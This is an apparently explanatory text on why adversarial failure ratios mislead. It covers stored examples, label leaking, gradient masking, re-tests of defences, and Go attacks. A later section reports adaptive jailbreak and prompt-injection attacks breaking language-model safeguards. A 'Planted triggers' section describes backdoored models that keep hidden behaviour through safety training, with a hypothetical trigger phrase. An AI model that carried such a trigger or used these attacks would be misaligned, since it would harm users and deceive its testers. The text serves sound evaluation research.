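Changing the judge has reversed the ranking of two models. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested a jailbreak on two of Anthropic's models, and a rule-based judge gave success ratios of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the ratios were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

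False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently on each try, a model that never gives a harmful response will appear to fail on 98% of requests when each is tried 392 times. Judge errors over many tries can therefore make the failure ratio far too high, whereas a weak attack makes it too low.

### No failures in *n* attempts

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, or about 5% when *p* is 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* attempts with no successes is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in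 a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people.

If a tester sees no failures in 300 attempts, the true failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule also assumes that later attempts come from the same source as the tester's. If the tester tried random inputs, the limit applies only to random inputs, not to those an attacker finds by searching. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* with an artificial task. The inputs were points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network had to tell which sphere each point was on.

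They trained the network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million random ones, and it made no errors. By the rule of three, its error rate is at most about 1.5 in 10 million. They then ran PGD along the surface of the spheres, so that every point it visited was a legitimate input with a known label. PGD found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

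In many dimensions, rare errors can be close to almost every input, because any region that covers even 1% of a 500-dimensional sphere is close to most of the rest of the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error for any classifier on this task. The limit is about 0.10 for a classifier that gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. In two dimensions, the same kind of network made no errors on the spheres after training on only 100 points. It is unclear how far the high-dimensional result applies to photographs, whose geometry is much harder to describe.

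### How many nearby points fail

Adversarial risk counts an input as a failure if even one permitted change fools the classifier. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, propose measuring how common such changes are. They choose a distribution over the permitted changes, such as a uniform one, and estimate the probability that a change drawn from it fools the classifier.

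For the three-weight classifier from the FGSM example, the changes that flip its answer fill one corner of the box of permitted changes, about 0.26% of its volume. A random change therefore has about a 0.26% chance of causing a failure, yet the input counts as a full failure towards adversarial risk. A tester who tried 300 random changes would have a 46% chance of seeing no failure, while FGSM finds one in a single step.

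In larger networks the failing region may be far too small to hit by chance. Webb and colleagues use a method called *multi-level splitting* to estimate its size:

1. Draw thousands of random points from the permitted changes, and keep the tenth that come closest to causing a failure.
2. Copy these points to restore the original number, and move each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes it back below the level just reached.
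3. Keep the best tenth again, and repeat until the points that remain cause failures.

Each round multiplies the estimated probability by about 0.1, so a region that takes eight full rounds to reach has a probability of about one in 100 million.

The test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 required properties and could not violate the rest. Ten billion random samples per property found no violation for 8 of the 172. Multi-level splitting found violations for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds per property, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling.

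The probability can also reveal trends that a yes-or-no count would miss. Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier through 100 passes of training designed to make it resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Failures also became rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 they began to rise again after about 20 passes.

Which measure is more useful depends on where the altered inputs come from. Zhang et al. (2022) argue in *PRoA* that worst-case checks can be too pessimistic for realistic applications. If random noise in a camera causes the changes, a failure rate of one in a billion may be acceptable. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more against an effective adversary. They also acknowledge that their method can miss failures that are too rare under the chosen distribution.

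## How the failure ratio can fall while the classifier stays easy to attack

A developer who has retrained a classifier compares its failure ratios before and after. The comparison means little unless the attacker was equally good both times, and retraining often changes that. The developer may have measured the new ratio on old examples, with an attack that the classifier has learned to recognise, or with an attack that has stopped working.

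### Scoring on stored examples

The cycle stores adversarial examples that fooled the old classifier, so the old classifier fails on 100% of them. Almost any other classifier will do better on these examples, even one that is just as easy to attack, because two classifiers rarely make exactly the same mistakes. Similarly, if a teacher gave the questions one student got wrong to a classmate of equal ability, the classmate would probably get some of them right.

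An experiment in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) shows how large this selection effect can be. The researchers trained two copies of Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet without adversarial training. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The researchers altered 1,000 test images to fool one copy, changing each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, and then showed the other copy the images that had fooled the first.

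FGSM examples fooled the other copy 56% to 58% of the time, depending on which copy they came from. A stronger attack takes many small steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. It fooled its target network on more than 99% of images, but its stored examples fooled the other copy only 13% to 15% of the time. So a developer who swapped one copy for the other would see the failure ratio on stored examples fall from 100% to about 14%. A fresh attack on the new copy would raise the ratio to about 99%.

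The stronger attack produced the larger false improvement. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of one network. Keeping every altered image, including those that failed to fool the first copy, does not remove the problem. The copy under attack misclassified 100% of the images from the stronger attack, while the other copy misclassified 32%, and these networks misclassify about 22% of clean images.

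A control experiment can measure the selection effect. The developer retrains the classifier a second time, with a new random start and everything else the same, but leaves out the adversarial examples. They then test both new classifiers on the same stored examples, excluding any used in training. Suppose the control fails on 40% of them and the adversarially trained classifier fails on 10%. Adversarial training accounts for only the drop from 40% to 10%, because retraining without adversarial examples also produces the drop from 100% to 40%. This 30-point gain applies only to attacks on the old classifier. To find out how well the new classifier resists an attacker who can search again, the developer has to attack it again.

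### One experiment with both scores

In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) started with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 92.4% accurate on clean images and attacked it in four ways. For each attack, they added 50,000 adversarial images to the 50,000 original training images and retrained the classifier. They then tested the retrained classifier on stored adversarial test images, attacked it again, and reported both results.

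| Attack | Failure ratio before retraining | Errors on stored images after | Failure ratio when attacked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 99% | 9.9% | 99% |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 100% | 9.2% | 99% |
| FGSM | 92.8% | 9.8% | 44.7% |
| Universal perturbation | 82% | 8.9% | 13% |

Retraining appears to have worked against all four attacks when the classifier is tested on stored images, because it gets about 8% of them wrong, roughly the same as for clean images. Under new attacks, its failure rate varies widely among the four methods. The pattern was the same on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where the failure rates after retraining were 99% for DeepFool and for Carlini and Wagner's attack, about 48% for FGSM and 22% for the universal perturbation.

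The two 99% results are weaker evidence against the classifier than they seem, because DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack have no fixed limit on how much they change an image and would succeed about as often against a much more robust classifier. Thakur and colleagues do not report how much the attacks had to change the images, the measure on which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw an improvement.

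The FGSM result is easier to interpret because the limit on each pixel was 0.07 both times. The classifier failed on 9.8% of the stored images and 44.7% of the fresh ones, so testing only on the stored images would have underestimated the failure ratio by a factor of more than four. Training with 9,000 adversarial images instead of 50,000 raised the fresh ratio only slightly, to 47.8%. PGD would probably have found more failures than FGSM.

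A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Thakur and colleagues used a neural network to generate the pattern, and treat the fall in the failure ratio from 82% to 13% as evidence that retraining works against black-box attackers. They conclude that retraining defends networks easily, because few attackers have continuous access to a classifier's gradients. One attack is too little evidence for that conclusion. A classifier trained on 50,000 images with the same pattern can learn to ignore that pattern and still be vulnerable to others. Thakur and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new generator against the retrained classifier. If they reused the old one, the 13% is itself a score on a stored example.

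### Label leaking

Fresh examples avoid the selection effect, but the tester must also choose an attack to make them with. Reusing the attack from training can give absurd results, even though it is the obvious choice. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean test images and rose to between 86.2% and 88.7% after FGSM had altered the same images, so FGSM was not working as an attack.

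The failure ratio can fall because of *label leaking*. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. Because FGSM takes only one step, the pattern is simple enough for a network to learn. The classifier can then infer the label from the pattern and classify the image correctly, although it may be no better at recognising the object.

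Kurakin and colleagues count a leak when the classifier gets an image right after an attack that used the correct label, but gets the same image wrong after an attack that did not. They re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier and found 79 leaks among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed them because genuine failures were much more common.

The leak disappears if the attack does not use the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing it with the network's own most likely answer, or aiming for the least likely one. A network that they trained and tested with a single step towards the least likely label had 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% under attack, so the attack lowered accuracy rather than raising it.

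However, it was not robust. The table shows the accuracy of two networks on clean images and on images attacked with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. One of the networks was adversarially trained, using images altered by a single step towards the least likely label.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 27.2% | 74.5% |
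| Many steps towards the least likely label | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The network was only about three points less accurate under the training attack than on clean images. An attack that repeated the same kind of step wiped out nearly all of the improvement from adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues reported this themselves, and noted that examples made by such iterative attacks rarely transfer from one network to another, which gives some protection against an attacker who doesn't have the weights. They also tried training on iterative examples, without any benefit, and suspected that much larger networks might be needed.

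### Catastrophic overfitting

Kurakin and colleagues' results show the gap between one-step and iterative attacks at the end of training, while Wong and colleagues saw it develop during training. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples that start from the original image, and at first it became reasonably robust. Then, within a couple of passes through the data, its accuracy under PGD fell to 0%, while its accuracy under FGSM kept improving. A developer who tracked only FGSM failures would have seen steady progress. The finished network still classified 85.2% of clean images correctly.

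Wong and colleagues think the collapse happens because FGSM examples are too uniform. Starting from the original image, FGSM moves a pixel by exactly ε or not at all. If ε = 0.1, a pixel with a value of 0.50 appears in training only as 0.40, 0.50 or 0.60. The network can learn the right answer at those values and still give a wrong one at 0.55. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the harmful changes tended to lie between zero and ε, whereas on a network that had not collapsed, they were mostly close to ε. Starting each FGSM step from a random point fills in the missing values, which would explain why doing so prevented the collapse.

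Whether the collapse happens can also depend on the random seed. Wong and colleagues trained ten digit classifiers, each with a different seed, using an earlier method that also used a random start but chose it from a more restricted set of points. Robust accuracy averaged 34.6%, with a spread of about 36 points, so some runs failed almost completely and others did fairly well. Ten runs with the group's own version averaged 86.2%, with a spread of less than one point.

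The check they recommend takes little computation. After each pass through the data, the developer runs five steps of PGD on one batch of training images and stops training if accuracy suddenly drops. Training images suffice because this failure shows up on them too, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on new images. Stopping in time left the CIFAR-10 network with 38.9% robust accuracy, but only 71.1% clean accuracy.

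### Gradient masking

Using PGD instead of the training attack reveals both problems, but PGD works only if the gradients are informative. *Gradient masking* occurs when a classifier's gradients become useless to an attack even though adversarial examples still exist.

In the FGSM example, the attack flipped the three-weight classifier's answer by moving the input from (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.7, 0.3). Suppose the developer now rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. A tiny change to a feature no longer affects the score, so the gradient is zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, so it leaves the input unchanged and the attack fails. But rounding doesn't change (0.4, 0.7, 0.3), so its score is still −0.05 and the classifier still gives the wrong answer. The failure ratio on this input has dropped from 100% to 0% with no gain in robustness.

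*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways in which a defence's design can cause masking, and a way around each.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. Rounding causes them, as does any other step a gradient cannot pass through, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get the classifier's answer, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can leave the input as it is. The gradient is then the same as before rounding was added, and FGSM finds the altered input again.

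*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that change the image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random crop, for example, may be misleading for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many random changes and follows the average.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when the defence passes the input through a long series of computations, for example by repeatedly cleaning up the image. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it reaches the input. The attacker can skip those stages by restricting the search to images that the clean-up leaves unchanged.

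Networks can also learn to mask their gradients without anyone designing them to. Adversarial training against a weak attack makes this more likely, because the training loss falls both when the network has no adversarial examples nearby and when the gradient leads the attack to harmless inputs.

### Re-testing published defences

Masking turned out to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested nine defences that claimed white-box robustness and had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks stayed within each defence's own threat model and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They reduced the accuracy of five of the seven to 5% or less.

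The other two were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, close to what they had claimed. Cascade adversarial training kept only 15% at ε = 0.015, which allows perturbations only about half as large. It makes adversarial examples with an iterative attack on one network, adds them to the training data of a second, and makes fresh examples for the second using only one-step attacks. The method that relied on stored and one-step examples did much worse, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

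The paper lists five results that should make a tester suspect masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger ε does not produce more failures.

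Some of these signs appear in earlier results. Kurakin and colleagues' FGSM-trained network became more accurate as the limit rose from 2 to 8 brightness levels. Examples made on Goodfellow and colleagues' old network fooled their new network slightly more often than FGSM examples made on the new network itself.

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack of its own, but these tests could still overstate robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and lowered the robust accuracy of all of them. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen teams, and twelve replied and confirmed the results.

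Some of the original tests used attacks that were too weak. One defence, which combined several networks trained to make different predictions, had a reported robust accuracy of 48%. The test used ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of ε, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues made the steps three times as large, and accuracy fell to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different attack reduced it to zero.

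Another defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that limit lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. If there are ten equally common classes, no classifier can get more than 10% of those squares right, so the attack used in that test must have failed. At a more common limit of 0.031, Tramèr and colleagues cut the defence's accuracy from 57% to 5%.

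Masking can also spoil the training. If the training attack cannot find adversarial examples, the developer is retraining on images that are barely adversarial. A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is nearly meaningless. An adversarially trained network with this defence seemed to have 50.0% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small random changes to each input, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what the same training achieves without the defence. They found several combinations of adversarial training with another defence that were less robust than adversarial training alone.

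One defence, which blends each input with random images before classifying it, still helped slightly. Its accuracy under attack fell from 57% to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the network without it. Tramèr and colleagues object to the tests more than to the ideas behind the defences. They also warn against copying their attacks, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Even AutoAttack, the standard automated suite, only partly broke two defences that they had broken completely by hand.

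### Checking whether the attack failed

Designing an attack by hand takes skill, but a program can detect some failed attacks from the traces they leave. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposed six checks for such traces.

Two of them check the gradients before the attack starts. The first raises an alarm if the gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it. The second draws 100 random points very close to the input and raises an alarm if the loss there differs from the loss at the input by 10% or more on average, which suggests the gradient is mostly noise.

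Three more checks concern the attack's progress. The first compares the loss at the end of the attack with the loss ten steps earlier. If the attack was still improving noticeably, it needed more steps. The second applies when the tester has attacked a simplified copy of the defence, and it finds images that fool the copy but not the defence itself. The third detects a programming mistake. Many versions of PGD return the last image they reach, even when that image doesn't fool the classifier and an earlier one did. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the four most widely used attack libraries. In their test of k-winners-take-all, the mistake hid adversarial examples for 23% of the images.

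The last check removes the limit on the size of the change and raises an alarm if the attack still fails.

Pintor and colleagues tried the checks on seven defences and repaired the attacks based on what they found. Each accuracy comes from 100 images, so it is a rough estimate.

| Defence | Main problems with the original attack | Robust accuracy before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unusable gradients | 95% | 1% |
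| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradients, discarded successes | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Noisy gradients, discarded successes, too few steps | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector based on random noise | Too few steps, tiny gradients | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack on a copy without compression | 74% | 1% |
| Detector with a "reject" class | Too few steps, attack stuck in that class | 75% | 3% |

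As a comparison, they attacked an adversarially trained network with 100 steps of PGD. It kept 48% accuracy and set off no alarms.

Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because other researchers had already shown that the original tests were wrong. The results therefore show that the checks recognise known mistakes, but are weaker evidence of how often they would catch new ones. Pintor and colleagues also acknowledge that a better attack may exist even when the checks find no problem. Two of the repairs, making an attack adaptive and steering it away from dead ends, still need a person.

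### The same mistakes with language models

Developers of safeguards for language models often test them on published lists of attack prompts. These prompts became well known because they worked on earlier models, so they are stored examples. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most defences no longer face strong adaptive attacks in testing, and they consider testing worse now than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

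Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in a document or message that make a model act against its user's wishes. The failure ratios originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and put no tight limit on computing power, most of the ratios rose above 90%. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that the scoring program had not counted failures as successes.

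Three of the twelve defenses trained a model on adversarial examples, so they are the closest to the cycle of attack and retraining. One of these, Meta SecAlign, had a failure ratio of 2% on a fixed set of prompt injections and 96% under an adaptive attack. Another, Circuit Breakers, failed on every harmful request in the test.

Some of the rise from 2% to 96% may come from having more tries, because the adaptive attacker could keep searching and the fixed attacks could not. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons of jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure how much effort an attacker needs to break each defence. They argue that a defence is not secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors, however long the attack takes to set up. That effort still matters to a developer deciding whether a safeguard is worth installing,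 and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attackers.

They think that training on a fixed set of attacks fails, but that training with attacks optimised inside the cycle has given image classifiers real robustness against the kinds of change used in training. The re-tests support this, since Mądry and colleagues' network and the similar one that Pintor and colleagues tested held up while the other defences failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds two reservations, that the method was hard to apply to ImageNet and that training on per-pixel changes gives only limited protection when the attacker measures distance in another way. Wong and colleagues have since weakened the first reservation by training a network on ImageNet in 12 hours that kept 43.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255.

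Applying the same remedy to language models is harder because the attacks take far more computation. Mądry and colleagues needed seven gradient steps for each CIFAR-10 image. The jailbreak attack GCG sends 512 queries at each of its 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. Nasr and colleagues report that such automated attacks are still unreliable and often do worse than skilled people.

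## Failures that the ratio does not count

A perfect attack would find a harmful permitted change whenever one exists, so neither weak attacks nor gradient masking could make the failure ratio too low. But the ratio would still cover only the permitted changes, rely on labels copied from the original inputs, and give every failure the same weight.

### Other kinds of change

Developers usually train a classifier against one kind of change, but an attacker may use another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. It classified 71.0% of test images correctly under that kind of attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between this and a change limited by the sum of all the pixel changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels. It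 fell to 8.7% when the second option was instead to rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. The failure ratio over all images was therefore 29%, 84% or 91%, depending on which changes the attacker could make.

Robustness to one kind of change sometimes carries over to another. A network trained against changes with a limited sum got 53.4% of images right under the per-pixel attack, but one trained against rotations and shifts got none right.

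The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues helps explain the conflict. It has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones that each lean towards the label by 0.03. A small change to every feature reverses only the weak ones. An attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but would need changes totalling 300 to cancel the lean of the weak features. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists small changes to everything and fails against one large change. A classifier that uses the weak features has the opposite problem. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, on this task, any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer.

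The conflict is milder for real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against pairs of changes, using whichever change in the pair was worse for each image. Accuracy was 61.1% for the pair with sum-limited changes and 65.7% for the pair with rotations. An attacker who combined a smaller rotation with weaker pixel changes lowered the 65.7% to 56.0%.

A developer cannot train against a kind of change that nobody has thought of. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. To measure this weakness, the researchers trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with six attacks that most of the networks had not been trained against. The attacks included elastic warping of the image, and artificial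 fog and snow whose density or direction was tuned to fool the network.

Their score divides a network's accuracy, summed over six sizes of change, by the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against the same attack. A score of 100 means the network did as well as networks trained against that attack. The table shows networks trained against per-pixel changes, with the limit on each change given in brightness levels out of 255.

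| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Score, per-pixel attack | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rose up to a limit of 4. From 4 to 32, the per-pixel score rose by another 16 points, while the score on unforeseen attacks fell by a quarter. A developer who tested only per-pixel changes would have chosen one of the last two networks.

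Limiting the total distance in training gave a better mean score on the unforeseen attacks, 50.7. Training against both kinds of limit took twice the computation and raised the mean only to 50.9. Kang and colleagues also found that one network seemed to resist elastic warping when the warps were small but failed on larger ones. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic warping can reduce robustness to other changes.

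Recent work still finds these gaps. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that networks trained for one size of change do substantially worse at another. It proposes a single network that takes the expected size as a setting, and this network did better even when the setting was wrong. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 240 ways of adapting pretrained image classifiers, all with per-pixel changes of up to 4/255, and tested the results on 23 kinds of change. Convolutional networks with ordinary pretraining on large labelled datasets often did best, so how well robustness carries over also depends on the network and its earlier training.

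Spam filters for text messages have a similar problem. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) retrained filters on some attacks and held others back for testing. The protection carried over almost completely to held-out attacks of the same type, but much less to attacks that replace letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets. The filter receives different character codes even though a person reads the same word.

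### When the classifier should change its answer

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep the same label when an input changes, which is a mistake if the change alters the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and some robust classifiers still labelled it "3". Tramèr and colleagues call this an *invariance* error. The failure ratio counts it as a success, and would count the correct label "5" as a failure, because the tester kept the original image's label.

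Reducing the usual kind of error can increase this one. Suppose that changing 20 pixels turns a particular 3 into a 5, while adding 30 specks to the background, each one pixel, leaves it a 3. If the developer trains the classifier to resist changes of up to 19 pixels, the specks may still fool it. If the developer raises the limit to 30 and training succeeds completely, the classifier calls every image within 30 pixels of the original a "3", which is right for the image with specks but wrong for the 5. Any limit high enough to cover the specks also covers the 5, so no limit is sure to prevent both errors.

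A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as the original classification task. The measure would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A classifier could then label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

To see how often invariance errors occur, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 MNIST digits and altered each one to resemble a nearby digit of another class. Forty people then labelled the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label. Of the 100 alterations, 21 succeeded at ε = 0.3 and 37 at ε = 0.4. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand at ε = 0.4, 88% of the alterations succeeded.

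One classifier tested on the ε = 0.4 images had a mathematical guarantee: for at least 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it give a different label from the original. It gave the original label for 96% of the automatically altered images but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee was correct, but it covered the original labels, which were no longer right for many of the altered images.

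Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with PGD at limits from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at higher limits agreed with people less often on images whose label had changed, and even those trained at limits below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network. The ordinary network agreed with people on only 33% of the images altered at ε = 0.3, and a PGD-trained network agreed on none, though these figures come from a small sample of about 20 images.

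A network can make such errors and still do well on the ordinary test set because MNIST digits are unusually tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 do not affect that number much. A network can learn this cue without learning the shape of an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but the networks trained at large limits still did worse than the ordinary network.

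The experiments used only MNIST because it was the one image task on which networks could resist large changes. Photographs could have the same problem once networks resist larger changes to them. A change of 16/255 per pixel can make a photograph of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. Some defences for CIFAR-10 aim to resist 32/255, which is enough to move an image towards another class. The usual limit is only 8/255, so invariance errors are probably much less common at that limit.

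### New strategies in Go

The rules of Go define exactly which moves the attacker can make, and nobody disputes who won. An attacker can still find strategies the defence has not encountered, because there are too many legal games to search them all. The attack that gets KataGo to misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones originally won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples by hand. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's practice games started from positions that showed the ring trick, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained that line of attackers further, and it learned a variant that worked. They also trained a new attacker from an early version of the original, and it found a different trick, which gets KataGo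 to give away two stones where the rule against repeating the board stops it from recapturing. The developer added both attacks to the training data in February 2024. Another attacker then beat the version from May of that year.

The table includes these attackers and two from the nine-round cycle described earlier.

| Attacker | Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
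|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original, trained further | December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Two-stone trick | December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Ring trick, larger ring | May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| New attacker | After nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Same new attacker | After nine rounds | 4,096 | 4% |
| Ninth attacker of the cycle | After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

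In each of the nine rounds, KataGo, searching 256 positions per move, quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its current attacker. A failure ratio measured on that attacker would have been below 5%. Retraining did make attacks harder. At 4,096 positions per move, the new attacker won only 4% of games, while the original had won 97%. But the ninth attacker was still effective at a far deeper search.

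The variants of the ring trick look almost the same to a human player, and even an amateur can learn to defend against them. KataGo seems to have learned a separate defence for each variant rather than the general idea. Its convolutional network isn't the cause, because a retrained attacker also beat a Go program that Tseng and colleagues trained with a vision transformer instead, winning 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

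Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest that attack methods that need less computation might let developers train against enough different attacks to cover the remaining strategies.

### Planted triggers

A language model may also have a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues trained such behaviour into models and found that it could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in testing but kept the behaviour.

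Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave when a prompt contains the phrase "blue lantern", and the model also misbehaves on the similar phrase "blue lamp". Testers who don't know the trigger find "blue lamp", add it to the training data with the correct response, and retrain. The model can fit the new data by learning to misbehave only on the exact phrase "blue lantern". If it does, another search of the same kind finds nothing and the failure ratio drops to zero, but "blue lantern" still causes the misbehavior as reliably as before. Fresh examples do not help unless the search happens to reach the trigger.

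The experiment shows that adversarial training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but not how often such behaviour arises when nobody has planted it.

### How serious and how common the failures are

A failure ratio counts a trivial mistake the same as a dangerous one. Suppose testers try to get a language model to comply with 80 requests that would cause minor harm and 20 that would cause serious harm. At first they succeed with 38 of the minor requests and 2 of the serious ones, so the failure ratio is 40%. After retraining they succeed with 5 minor and 10 serious requests, so the ratio falls to 15%. If a serious failure does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, total harm rises from 238 units to 1,005.

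To estimate the harm in practice, the developer also needs to know how often each kind of request occurs:

expected harm = sum over kinds of input of (frequency × chance of failure × harm per failure).

The failure ratio estimates only the chance of failure, and it averages over whatever mixture of inputs the tester chose.

The classes in an image task may also differ in importance. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, would care much more about buses than aeroplanes. When Jain and colleagues altered three-dimensional scenes, their classifier's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 88.3% on aeroplanes and from 96.9% to zero on buses.

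False alarms matter too, and how harmful they are depends on what the filter is used for. Salman and colleagues combined several spam filters and blocked a message if even a minority of them flagged it. This stopped more altered spam but also more legitimate messages. They therefore recommend different settings for one-time passwords and bank messages, where wrongly blocking a message is harmful, than for traffic with a lot of marketing.

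Ordinary inputs may cause more failures than attackers do. Amerehi and Healy tested their ImageNet networks on images with common defects such as blur, noise and bad weather. Adversarial training lowered the networks' error under PGD but raised their average error on these images from 58.1% to 71.4%. It would therefore have made a photo app worse if nobody was attacking it.

When attackers do exist, they may not use the changes that researchers test. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker usually can't make precise pixel changes in the physical world, where a camera takes the picture. Kang and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Gilmer and others to argue that real attackers don't limit themselves to small pixel changes. They may make changes that people can plainly see.

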